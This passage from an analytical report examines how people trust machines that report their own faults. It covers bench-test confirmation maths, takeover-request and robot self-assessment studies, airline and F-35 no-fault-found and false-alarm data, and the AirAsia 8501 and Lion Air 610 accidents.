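where *q* is the share of reports that are true, *s* is the chance that the bench detects a real fault and *e* is the chance that it fails a healthy unit. With this bench, a monitor whose reports are true 90% of the time has 36% of them confirmed, and one whose reports are true half the time has 21%. The better monitor still comes out ahead, but a gap of 40 points shrinks to 15, which would be easy to miss in a small number of reports.

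An improved monitor can appear to get worse. Suppose an old monitor reports 20 permanent faults, all of which the bench finds, and gives 10 false alarms. Two-thirds of its reports are true, and the same two-thirds are confirmed. Engineers then upgrade it to detect 30 intermittent faults as well, of which the bench finds 12. Now 50 of its 60 reports are true, or 83%, but the bench confirms only 32 of them, or 53%. (These figures assume that no healthy unit fails the bench test.) The monitor would seem less reliable to the technicians, even though all its new reports are correct, because they describe the faults that the workshop is worst at finding.

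A department that knows how good its bench is can correct for this. Rearranging the formula gives

*q* = (share confirmed − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

In the example, (0.286 − 0.02) / (0.4 − 0.02) recovers the true share of 70%. But *s* is hard to know, because a workshop cannot easily count the intermittent faults its own tests miss. It could estimate *s* by testing units with known intermittent faults, or by sending a sample of units that passed to a more sensitive tester.

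A simpler change would be to label each clean check by whether the test would probably have found the reported fault. Only checks that probably would have found it should count much against the monitor. But a department that disregards the rest will also overlook false reports from a broken monitor, because a healthy unit passes a weak test too. If one aircraft keeps producing reports that have been checked only with weak tests, somebody still has to swap the unit and see whether the reports continue.

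## Does a machine gain or lose trust by reporting its own limits?

Reporting a limit usually does little to reduce people's trust in a machine, and admitting a failure they have already noticed can help it regain some trust. Researchers know much less about reports of failures that people cannot see. This evidence is more relevant to self-reported faults than the alarm experiments were, because these cars and robots reported on what they could do or had just done wrong. But many of the cars' requests concerned something on the road, such as a deer or a stopped bus, and people working with robots could usually see whether a failure had happened.

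### Takeover requests with no apparent cause

A Level 3 automated car drives itself in certain conditions. The driver can read or answer emails, but must take control when the car issues a takeover request. The request means the system cannot continue, either because something in the car has failed or because it cannot handle the road ahead. A driver who looks up and sees a clear road can rule out most hazards but not a failed sensor, so a request with no apparent cause is often an unconfirmed report.

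TU Dresden and DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, studied automated cars' takeover requests on a test track. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes the first experiment, with 36 people. In one situation, the car requested a takeover when there was no danger, and people took control successfully whether they had been watching the road or doing a task on a tablet. In three others, the car did something dangerous, such as drifting into the opposite lane, without requesting a takeover. Depending on the situation, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among people doing the tablet task, and 24% to 61% among those watching the road. The university's account includes no trust ratings.

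The second experiment did measure trust. According to DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), 49 people with no experience of automated cars rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a safety driver in the passenger seat steered it with a hidden joystick. After several uneventful laps, some participants got a takeover request with no apparent cause, and the others got one with the message "sensor malfunction" on the display. Trust in the system's reliability fell overall, but not significantly more in the group that got no reason.

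Both groups also watched the traffic more afterwards. Among people whose request had no apparent cause, the share of time they spent looking at the road and the controls rose from 35% to about 44%. The request seems to have mattered more than whether it had an apparent cause. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the car later drifted into the oncoming lane without warning, and DEKRA's summary does not separate the effects of the two events.

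In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) at the University of Michigan gave drivers in a simulator many more false requests to take over. They analysed data from 59 students, who each drove through eight events while playing Tetris. One group received eight valid requests, a second received four valid and four false ones, and a third received only four because the car failed to make the others. Every 25 seconds, drivers rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10. Trust averaged 7.97 when every request was valid, 7.70 when half were false and 5.60 when the car missed half. The difference between the first two averages was not significant.

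The researchers had told drivers in the second group that false requests could occur, and a false request did little more than pause their game. Both probably reduced the effect of false requests. Drivers also gave most of their ratings during uneventful driving, which would shrink any difference between the groups, but missed requests still lowered the average rating by more than two points.

The average may hide large differences between drivers. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) sorted 70 participants from the same experiment into 31 "believers", 23 "oscillators", whose trust swung with recent events, and 16 "disbelievers". They report that false requests had less effect on believers, while disbelievers saw them as severe malfunctions. However, the sorting was based partly on participants' trust ratings during the drive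 and the type of error each had met, so we cannot tell how much these reactions depended on attitudes people already held. Disbelievers did report less trust in self-driving cars before the drive.

In *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, Chen and Liu (2025) had sixty people take six simulated drives with 15 events each. The car judged 93%, 80% or 60% of the events correctly, making one, three or six errors per drive. The errors in any one drive were either all false requests or all missed requests. At 80% and 60% reliability, drivers trusted the car more when its errors were false requests than when they were missed ones.

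There was also no sign of a cry-wolf effect. After a false request, people responded to the next one about 0.14 seconds faster, but the change was not significant. After a missed request, they responded 0.41 seconds more slowly.

Trust rose a little when the car was right again but never returned to the level of the most reliable drives. The design left little time for trust to recover, since as few as three correct events followed the last error. Even someone who judged the car fairly would still take six errors into account after three successes.

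Missed requests did more harm than false ones here, whereas false alarms often did the wider damage in the experiments on alarms and silence. One likely reason is that a missed request leaves the car heading for an obstacle, while a false one takes only a few seconds of the driver's time. The earlier experiments also relied more on behaviour than on trust ratings. DEKRA's passengers watched the road more after a single false request, so people's behaviour may change even when their trust ratings stay stable.

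### When the car reports its own malfunction

Drivers may mind a request more if the problem is in the car. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which people lost more trust after internal errors, such as sensor errors, than after external ones, such as roadblocks.

*The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) describes two simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 people, in which a car reported its own malfunction. The car gave a visual and audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The first experiment also included ordinary takeover requests. The table shows trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and combines the first experiment's two groups for the takeover requests.

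| Event | People | Before | Just after | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Second takeover request | 31 | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, not explained beforehand | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, explained beforehand | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

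A malfunction that nobody had explained cost about half a point of trust, and the loss had gone by the next rating. The first takeover request cost about a quarter of a point, which also came back. Trust did not recover after the second request, although the experiment ended soon afterwards. (Some ratings, including those just after a malfunction, used a slightly longer questionnaire. People who had no malfunction gave similar ratings on both versions, so this probably explains little of the drop.)

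The last group in the table had learned before driving that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They had also practised such a stop. Their trust did not dip significantly, and the warning had not significantly lowered it initially. The explanation probably mattered more than the practice, because people in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, but without being given a reason, and they still lost trust. But the groups were small, and the researchers tested each group separately for a dip but did not test whether the dips differed in size.

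### Does it help to attach a reason?

Reasons given with a request to intervene, or just after it, have done less to raise trust. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, describe an earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues in which the car explained each request 14 seconds after making it. Half of the 40 participants got explanations. These participants felt that they understood the car better, but they did not trust or accept it more. They lost some trust after a request caused by roadworks, while the others did not. Perhaps the explanation made them notice that the car could not handle such an ordinary situation.

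Matsuo and colleagues then tested what people had understood. Their simulated car could not cope with sharp curves or with fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. One group of 15 people heard only "Take over!", and a second also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!". A third group heard the cause too, and then a fuller reason after switching the automation back on, for example that the car struggles to recognise lanes and other vehicles in fog that thick.

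The third group understood the car's limits better. When the car later failed to make a takeover request, most of them took over anyway, and the group had fewer collisions than the others. The research questions covered workload, understanding and driving, but not trust. For safety, the result on understanding may be more useful than one on trust, since a driver who knows when the car will reach its limits depends less on its requests.

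A reason can also make a report easier to check. A driver can look for thick fog but not for a "sensor malfunction". Likewise, if a maintenance report reads "signal lost during vibration", the workshop knows what to recreate in its test. However, a reason can be wrong, and it can raise trust that the machine does not deserve, as in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues.

### Grading a report by likelihood

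Most fault reports are either on or off, so a signal that barely crosses the limit looks the same as one far beyond it. A likelihood alarm can avoid this by having a second, higher limit with its own message. Suppose such a limit divides the 420 reports in the first section's table as follows:

| Message | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault probable" | 30 | 38 | 44% |
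| "Fault possible" | 10 | 342 | 3% |
| Both | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |

The monitor detects the same faults as before, but people can now treat the two messages differently. In the earlier airline example, replacing a unit was worthwhile above a 5% chance of a fault. With a single message, the airline should replace all 420 units, for $2.1 million. With two, it should replace only the 68 in the first row, for $340,000, and accept an expected loss of $1 million from the ten faults in the second row. That saves $760,000. The gain depends on strong signals being more likely than weak ones to come from real faults. Grading should also make people more selective, with most acting on "probable" and fewer on "possible".

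A report that gives the probability of a fault is harder to refute with a single check than a plain report of a fault. If a monitor reports a 30% chance of a fault and the unit turns out to be healthy, the monitor may still have been right about the odds. To test it, a workshop would have to collect many such reports and see whether about 30% of the units were faulty. Even that test would be unreliable if the bench missed many faults. The bench in the earlier examples would find faults in only about 13% of the units, even if the monitor's 30% figure were accurate.

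A car can also grade a request by urgency. In one simulator study, the car first asked drivers to watch the road, then asked them to take over only if a pedestrian made it necessary. Drivers responded faster and reported more trust than when they got only the takeover request.

### Robots and classifiers that state their confidence

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested statements of confidence that a robot made before it started work. In an online game, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. They could drive it themselves, let it drive itself or abandon the task. Before each task in some rounds, the robot ran 100 simulations of the route and rated its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received random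 ratings instead.

People adjusted how much they let the robot drive. The researchers measured this as

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

which runs from −1 when the person makes every move to +1 when the robot does. The value was significantly lower after "bad" or "very bad" than after the three higher ratings. Teams also failed less often with accurate statements than with none. Some of that improvement may have come from giving up, as people abandoned more tasks when they saw a statement. Giving up cost three of a task's five points and falling into a crater cost all five, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was above 60%.

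The robot's accurate statements did not significantly raise people's trust in it, but how well it drove had a large effect. Conlon and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire asked about the robot's performance, and that people may not have counted its statements as part of its performance.

People tended to follow the statements whether they were accurate or random. A random "very bad" from a robot that would have reached the goal is a false report of a limit, so this experiment came close to testing how such reports affect trust. The researchers plotted trust after random statements but left those ratings out of their statistical tests.

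*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared good and poor self-assessment more directly. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, an American research company, worked with two image classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. For each picture, the classifier displayed "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture themselves. Participants then saw the classifier's label and its confidence.

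One classifier used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its measure of confidence. Such probabilities are often high for wrong labels and low for right ones. The other used a separate network that the researchers had trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first round, with eight people, the change had these effects:

| | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
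| Times people stepped in unnecessarily, out of 50 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels people let through, out of 50 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with the trained self-assessment, and about 52% higher in a second round with eight other people. Both classifiers labelled pictures equally well, so the difference came from how well they reported their own limits. The comparison does not separate needless requests for help from missing ones, so it does not show which reduced trust more. The participants were few and experienced with AI, and the researchers had applied for a patent on the system.

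Both classifiers reported their limits, so the result supports accurate reports over inaccurate ones but does not show whether reporting is better than not reporting. Warmsley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues in which showing a classifier's confidence did not raise trust. They think this was because that experiment used the poorer measure.

### Admitting a failure that people have seen

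When a machine reports a failure that was already visible, people mainly learn from the report that the machine can detect its own mistakes. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six picture puzzles with a robot arm, which failed during three of them. The arm froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

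Each participant experienced all three of the robot's reactions, one per failure. After one failure, the robot continued without comment. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. After the remaining failure, it named the mistake, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected it.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. For the misplaced piece and the failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure. The vague admission worked about as well as the precise one, even though the robot then left the repair to the person. Some participants welcomed the request for help, but others took it as a sign that the robot was incapable.

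The effect may not come from the admission alone. Both admissions included an apology, and people were unsure what to do next when the robot stayed silent. One participant first thought the misplaced piece was their own mistake, so an admission can also make clear who was wrong.

Apologising and diagnosing seem to affect different kinds of trust. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, asked 326 people about a guide robot that had made an error. Participants considered the robot more capable if it identified the mistake and said how it would fix it than if it only apologised. But they liked the apologetic robot more, and only the simple apology made them more willing to use it. Capability probably matters most for a fault monitor, because a technician needs to know whether the monitor can tell a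 bad unit from a good one, and an apology is no evidence of that.

Repeating a failure can undo the benefit of promising to do better. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had not responded to its first failure.

### Reporting a failure that nobody saw

Nearly all the robot evidence covers limits stated in advance or failures that people had seen. The closest case to an unseen failure is the robot that froze. People could see the pause, but many did not consider it a failure, and one called it "processing time". Announcing the freeze made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues say in their discussion that the announcement lowered trust, but their tests did not establish this. An average of only 18 people encountered each combination of failure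 and reaction, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

In the experiments by Kraus and colleagues, the simulated car also reported a failure that its driver could not see. But the driver did see the car pull over, and nobody suggested that the malfunction was not real.

DEKRA's experiment is the only one of these in which a machine clearly reported a failure in itself that had not happened. The "sensor malfunction" was staged, and a person was steering the car throughout. Participants had no reason to doubt the message and no way to check it, so their reactions are evidence of how people treat a plausible report. The experiment did not test what happens to trust after a technician checks the sensor and finds it working.

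None of these experiments gave people a specific report of a past failure and then a check that found nothing. In a simple test, a robot could announce that it had not closed its gripper when it had placed the piece correctly. Half the participants could watch it work, and the other half could receive the result of a check later, without seeing it work. Those who watched would probably trust it less, as people did with the classifier that judged its own labels poorly. The others might trust it more at first because it appeared to be admitting a mistake.

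## What do maintenance crews do with faults that the workshop cannot find?

Crews usually have to act before anyone knows whether a reported fault was real. They may reset the system and release the aircraft, replace the unit most likely to be at fault, or replace every unit that could be responsible. Some airlines track units that repeatedly return to the workshop, and some technicians stop believing the built-in test. Maintenance resembles the case of an unconfirmed report more closely than most experiments do, because the machine reports its own faults and a workshop then checks them. But the records of what crews did seldom include what they believed.

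### One fault, from the warning to the workshop

Suppose a sensor on an airliner sometimes goes out of limits. The built-in test flags it, and the central maintenance computer, which collects fault reports from the whole aircraft, lists the fault after landing. The technician doubts the diagnosis and has little time before the next departure, so they replace the control computer that uses the sensor's signal instead of the sensor itself. The control computer sits in a rack and is easy to change. The message disappears and the workshop finds no fault in the computer, but two flights later the sensor goes out of limits again.

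In 1995, David Hope of Cathay Pacific described cases on the airline's new Airbus A330s and A340s in which the built-in test was right but the workshop tested a different part from the one at fault, as Hardeman reported in *Flight International*. A verdict of no fault found applies only to the part the technician sent in, so it may not show whether the original report was right.

The fault report itself can also be wrong. A brief change in voltage, as the aircraft switches from its auxiliary power unit to an engine's generator, can trigger a report when nothing has failed. One real fault can set off reports from many healthy units. An insect in the tube that senses airspeed may show up as a fault in the air data computer, and then in every unit that uses its data. The collision-avoidance system reports that it has failed if somebody has pulled the radio altimeter's circuit breaker, and one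 manufacturer says technicians have replaced the collision-avoidance unit as a result.

A fault that appears in flight may have gone by the time a technician looks for it on the ground. Carroll (2001), in *Component No Fault Found*, notes that a built-in test is little help when it reports that the system is OK. Even a test that logged the fault in flight may not show whether it came from the unit, from another unit's signal or from the wires between them. The article gives no data and draws on Carroll's years of hands-on maintenance and later experience managing reliability engineering at US Airways.

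### How often does the workshop find nothing?

Airlines gave some figures in 1995, and Hardeman's article collects three of them:

| Airline | Units counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Airways | Avionics units removed for apparent defects | No fault found in 38% |
| Thai Airways | One type of flight-display interface unit on Boeing 747-400s | No fault found in more than 50% |
| Cathay Pacific | Avionics computers removed from A330s and A340s | Hardware failure confirmed in less than 20% |

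British Airways put the cost at £34 million a year. The Cathay Pacific figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because some of the computers it covers had software faults, which are real but are not hardware failures. It also dates from the aircraft's first years in service, when some of the computers were still being developed.

These percentages do not measure the share of fault reports that were false, because crews also remove units in response to pilots' complaints, not just built-in tests, and sometimes remove the wrong unit. The figures also describe aircraft from three decades ago. Ten years later, Jensen (2005), in *Editor's Note*, still found that ratios varied by source and that firm statistics were hard to establish.

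Jensen also describes how Dassault Falcon, which sells business jets, tried to reduce the problem by recording which operators and repair shops produced the most verdicts of no fault found. If one of two shops repairing the same part had more than the other, the company sent auditors to check its testing. If an operator had more than others using the same part, staff visited to see how it traced faults. The company said this cut such verdicts by up to 30%. Although this is the company's own account, and 30% may be the best case, it suggests that a good share of the verdicts came from how people diagnosed and tested, which they could change.

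Only 15% of Dassault Falcon's no-fault-found cases came from operators of older aircraft. Newer aircraft are more complex, but they are also under warranty, so their operators have less reason to hesitate before sending in a suspect part. The price of a check therefore affects how many reports end with no fault found, even if the machines are equally accurate.

### The F-35's false alarms

The F-35 fighter has an especially ambitious system for reporting its own faults. Diagnostics on the aircraft generate fault codes, which ground software called ALIS processes for the maintainers. According to a widely quoted figure, 80% of the faults ALIS identified were false positives.

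The 80% figure began as a spoken estimate. Air Force Times' *Problems plaguing F-35's next-gen maintenance system* (2015) reports that members of a congressional subcommittee visited Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and asked maintainers how many false positives they saw, and the maintainers said 80%. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Turner, repeated the number at a hearing on 14 April 2015 and said it had taken him aback. The Navy's acquisition chief replied that false positives were a "very real concern", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*. His reply acknowledged the problem but did not confirm the number.

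Measurements suggest that the maintainers may have been generous. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, published preliminary figures for the six months to April 2016. The blocks are successive versions of the aircraft's capabilities, and Block 3 is the newest.

| Measure | Required | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours in the sample | – | 61 | 6,440 | 6,111 |
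| Flight hours per false alarm | 50 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | – | 135 | 19 | 19 |
| Detectable failures correctly detected | 98% | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| Electronic faults traced to one component | 90% | 65% | 64% | 42% |

Block 3 aircraft gave about two false alarms per flight hour, 100 times the permitted rate. If each valid event matched one report, 19 false alarms for every valid event would mean that 95% of reports were false. The maintainers' figure was 80%, but they were speaking a year earlier about what they saw on their screens, and valid events probably don't match reports one to one. The Block 1 ratio is also uncertain, because 61 flight hours would have included only about five valid events.

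The diagnostics still caught 93% of the failures they could detect. This is a real example of the pattern in the first section's table, where a monitor finds most faults but nearly all of its reports are wrong.

The true rate of false alarms was probably higher than the table shows. DOT&E counted a fault code as a false alarm only if a maintainer signed off a work order stating that the problem had not occurred. Supervisors regularly saved time by cancelling codes they recognised as false without opening a work order. If they cancelled a true report by mistake, no inspection followed and the record did not show the mistake.

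Maintainers often reran built-in tests to see whether a fault code was true. This is quick, but it cannot rule out a defective monitor. They also had a troubleshooting tool that listed possible causes in order of probability and was effective about 70% of the time. When it failed, they could ask the manufacturer's engineers, whose final answer took several days on average. DOT&E warned that poor diagnostics could desensitise maintainers to real faults. This cry-wolf effect is a reasonable prediction, but DOT&E gave no measurement of it.

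It is hard to tell how much the diagnostics improved. The average time between false alarms fell from 0.59 flight hours in May 2013 to 0.23 in May 2014. By 2016 it had risen again, but it was still far below the requirement. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for the 2017 fiscal year describes a planned software filter to reduce false alarms, and The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* reports that DOT&E later credited a patch with helping to filter them. But a filter stops codes from reaching maintainers, so fewer alarms after a patch do not show that the aircraft's diagnostics had become more accurate.

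The 2017 report also describes how one application in the maintenance software used fault codes to list aircraft as unable to perform any mission, while another listed the same aircraft as able to. Testers had first noted this in 2012. In its report for 2019, DOT&E wrote that users still lacked confidence in ALIS, but they also complained about bad data and slow procedures, so false alarms alone cannot explain this. By 2024 the military was gradually replacing ALIS with a successor.

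### What crews do, and how well anyone knows it

The F-35 report documents that crews regularly cancel codes and repeat tests. Most accounts of what airline maintenance crews do come from managers and manufacturers, who describe familiar habits without recording how often they occur.

One habit is "shotgun" troubleshooting, which means replacing every unit that could have caused the fault. If an aircraft has turned back because of a fault but everything works on the ground, a technician who changes one unit at a time risks a second turn-back. Carroll therefore considers it more prudent to change all the likely units at once and let the workshop test them.

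Replacing several units at once raises the rate of no fault found. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of three units, and the workshop's test is perfect. If the crew replaces all three, the fault is gone, and two of the three units pass their tests. If the crew replaces one unit at a time until the fault stops, it removes two units on average, one of them healthy. The rate of no fault found falls from 67% to 50%, though every fault report was true in both cases. But the aircraft has, on average, one more failure in service before the crew finds the right unit. An airline that rewards technicians for a low rate may therefore encourage repeat failures.

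Crews can also reset the system, which is easier still. Hardeman distinguishes "soft" faults, which disappear when someone presses reset or cuts the power, from "hard" faults, which return when the power comes back on. A successful reset is weak evidence that the report was false, because an intermittent fault or a software error can disappear in the same way. None of these sources gives a figure for how often crews reset a system and release the aircraft. Cathay Pacific had a better check for some soft faults because its flight simulators used many of the same units as its aircraft. Staff could put a suspect unit in a simulator and watch it work as part of a whole system.

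Tracking units by serial number can identify what Carroll calls rogue units. A rogue unit repeatedly fails soon after installation, shows the same fault each time, and always passes its bench test, yet replacing it fixes the aircraft. Tracking amounts to the swap test from the second section, spread over several aircraft and months of ordinary work. If the same fault follows one box from aircraft to aircraft, a defective monitor elsewhere in each aircraft is an unlikely explanation.

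In a large fleet, such a list can include healthy units by chance. If a healthy unit has a 10% chance of an early removal each time a crew fits it, one in 1,000 will be removed early three times in a row. An airline with 2,000 such units should expect about two. Most of these would be cleared if the airline listed only units that had the same fault each time and whose removal cured it each time. Carroll adds that an airline also needs the maintenance history of each aircraft, and that without both sets of records it would do better to ignore its no-fault-found count than to blame the technicians.

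Some technicians also disbelieve built-in tests. A development engineer at British Airways called the tests a "dismal failure". Hope thought the new Airbus system reliably identified faulty components, but still saw technicians remove the wrong ones because they had learned to distrust such tests on other aircraft. Beliefs about an AI system similarly carried over from one task to the next in the study by Biswas and colleagues, but among the technicians the distrust passed from an old machine to a different and better one.

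This kind of distrust can reinforce itself. If a technician ignores a correct diagnosis and sends in a healthy computer, the workshop will find no fault. Anyone who counts that as a false alarm will trust the built-in test less because of the technician's mistake. Some component makers tried to break the habit by offering to refund their service charge if the airline sent the test's readout with the unit.

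Trust could apparently recover too. Boeing's chief mechanic, Jack Hessburg, said that mechanics began a 1,000-cycle test programme on the Boeing 777 telling each other not to believe the maintenance computer, but were saying the opposite by the end. This is an anecdote and may be optimistic, since Hessburg worked for the manufacturer and only a dozen 777s were in airline service at the time. If it is right, trust probably recovered because mechanics in a test programme find out whether the computer was correct, which airport technicians often don't.

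### The loose screw

Maintenance engineers told a story in 2012 about a fighter aircraft whose flight controls had locked on two widely separated occasions. The maintainers always had another plausible explanation, but none was conclusive, and pilots were reluctant to fly the aircraft while the cause was unknown.

In the end, the unit grounded the aircraft. Staff locked the key in a safe, put the aircraft on jacks in the middle of the hangar, and worked through the possible causes one by one. They found a loose screw inside the sealed box at the base of the control column. Manoeuvres in flight could shift the screw into a crevice, where it jammed one of the control rods. On the ground, the screw stayed out of the way and the controls moved freely.

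In this case the pilots reported the fault and no built-in test was involved, so the machine was not reporting on itself. The story gives no date or aircraft type, and the engineers who tell it were promoting a tester for intermittent electrical faults. But the pilots had the same problem as anyone with an unconfirmed report, and they were right to be reluctant, because clean checks on the ground gave them almost no reason to feel safer. The engineers thought the maintainers had also lost the crews' confidence, built up over many years, as pilots who had stopped trusting one aircraft began to doubt the people who certified it.

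### What can engineers change?

Most engineering remedies reduce false alarms, and several do so by letting more real faults go unreported. NASA's guide to the subject explicitly excludes failures that a system does not report.

Voting is an exception in some cases, because it can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a machine had three of the monitors from the first section's table, with independent errors, for the same 1,000 cases:

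| Report a fault when | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of reports true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor flags it | 40 | 10 | 380 | 9.5% |
| At least two of three flag it | 45 | 5 | 334 | 12% |
| All three flag it | 26 | 24 | 61 | 30% |

A majority vote improves every column, though not by much when the monitors are this poor. Requiring all three to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses nearly half of the faults. Voting also requires a lot of extra equipment, as NASA notes. Independence is hard to achieve, since a bad signal from a shared sensor will corrupt the results of every computer that uses it. A majority vote will also reject a real fault that only one monitor can detect.

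It costs less to have the machine report a fault only after it has persisted for a set time. Hope gave the example of a warning whose delay is shorter than the time a valve takes to move. If a healthy valve needs two seconds and the delay is one second, the machine will report a fault every time the valve moves. A delay of three seconds prevents these false reports, but the machine will also fail to report a worn valve that now takes 2.9 seconds. The 777's designers made its maintenance computer more tolerant of uneven power, and presumably accepted that it would miss some real faults that were brief.

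In early service, the A340 displayed more than 50 messages after each flight, and Airbus said it had reduced this to about five. Airlines could also switch on a filter that hid known nuisance messages while Airbus investigated them. This reduced the clutter for technicians, but if a real fault triggered one of the hidden messages, they would not see it.

Tests inside each unit reduce a different error, blaming the wrong unit. NASA recommends putting most built-in tests there, so that a failed test points directly to something a technician can replace. These tests are likely to miss wiring faults, so NASA also keeps some tests of the whole system. Hessburg and an engineer at a component maker agreed that when no test can narrow a fault down to one unit, the computer should report this and refer the mechanic to the fault-isolation manual, without listing every possible cause. The diagnosis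 then looks less precise, but the mechanic may avoid sending several healthy units to the workshop.

Recording the conditions at the time of a report helps the workshop and shows designers which limits to change, although it does not by itself remove any false alarms or misses. NASA advises engineers to trace the cause of every anomaly that does not match a known failure, and to build tests whose limits they can adjust later. It also advises restricting the number of signals, the sampling rate and the period covered, because otherwise the data become unmanageable. Any of these restrictions could exclude the data that would have explained a rare fault.

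The remaining remedy is to make the check more like a flight by reproducing the vibration, cold or other conditions present when the fault was reported. The engineers who told the screw story describe a British Tornado jet with a clutch in its engine accessories that kept engaging without a command. Over more than five years, maintainers spent over 500 hours on it and replaced more than 30 parts. The cause was a circuit breaker in another system that worked normally after a reset but lost contact when it vibrated.

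They also report that a tester which monitors every circuit continuously found intermittent faults in 130 of 195 radar units from F-16 fighters. After repairs, the average time between failures rose from 289 hours to 729. This improvement is more persuasive than the number of faults found, even though the people reporting it were promoting the tester. A very sensitive test might find harmless flaws in two-thirds of any batch, but repairing harmless flaws should not make radars run more than twice as long between failures. Sensitive tests can still reject sound equipment. If a workshop shakes units harder than any flight would, it will miss fewer intermittent faults but begin to fail units that had nothing wrong with them.

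## What happened when crews faced unconfirmed reports in flight?

A flight crew may have only minutes to judge a fault report, compared with the weeks a workshop can take, and can often check it only against other instruments. The four cases below all involve machines that reported their own faults. Two airliners reported real faults, passed their tests on the ground and later crashed. On another airliner, a unit failed in a way that no later test could reproduce. The crew of a space station took shelter from a leak that did not exist.

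### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya in Indonesia to Singapore gave its pilots the same caution four times in under 15 minutes. The caution meant that the rudder travel limiter, which stops the rudder moving too far at high speed, had failed. The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), lists 23 maintenance entries about the limiter on this aircraft in 2014: seven by the end of September, two in October, five in November and nine in December. The limiter failed more often than this, including 22 times on two flights on 19 December, which the airline logged as a single event.

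All 23 entries end with a satisfactory result. Technicians usually ran a built-in test, often after resetting one or both of the computers that control the limiter, and the test passed. If the fault persisted, the manual called for a new electronic module in the limiter. KNKT found that nobody seemed to have considered this, because each report was closed once the test passed. The airline had a procedure for repetitive defects but treated every new report as a new fault.

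On 25 December the fault came back soon after the system passed a test, and an engineer replaced one of the two computers. A workshop examined the removed computer and recorded "reported fault not confirmed".

The technicians evidently concluded each time that they had fixed the fault. The pilots' conclusions are harder to establish. The captain of the accident flight had also been in command on 25 December, when the engineer reset the computers on the ground by pulling their circuit breakers. The captain asked whether pilots could do the same, and the engineer replied that they could reset the computers whenever the instruction appeared on the cockpit display.

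After each of the first three cautions on 28 December, the pilots followed the displayed procedure, switching the computers off and on with a button, and the limiter worked again. After the fourth, the flight recorder captured the same pattern as when the engineer had pulled the breakers. KNKT concluded that somebody had probably pulled them in flight. The aircraft's handbook did not list these breakers among those crews could reset in the air, though KNKT found the handbook's wording ambiguous.

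Cutting power to both computers disconnected the autopilot and removed the automatic protection against stalling. The rudder moved two degrees and the aircraft began to roll, but neither pilot responded for nine seconds. The co-pilot then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell into the sea. All 162 people on board died.

The cautions had been correct, but the fault was in the limiter rather than the computer that the workshop had examined. Investigators recovered the limiter and found cracked solder joints in both channels of its electronic module. Repeated heating and cooling had probably caused the cracks, which could intermittently break the connection.

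The fault was also fairly harmless, but an attempt to clear it created the danger. When the limiter fails, the rudder limit stays at its last setting and the autopilot keeps working, so the crew could have continued to Singapore with the caution showing.

### Lion Air 610

On 26 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX only a few months old began to display flags showing that the captain's speed and altitude readings had failed. Aviation Safety Network lists several repair attempts. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing.

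On the next flight, to Jakarta, the aircraft reported faults in itself by displaying messages that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain's control column also shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall, but this was a false alarm about how the aircraft was flying, not a self-reported fault.

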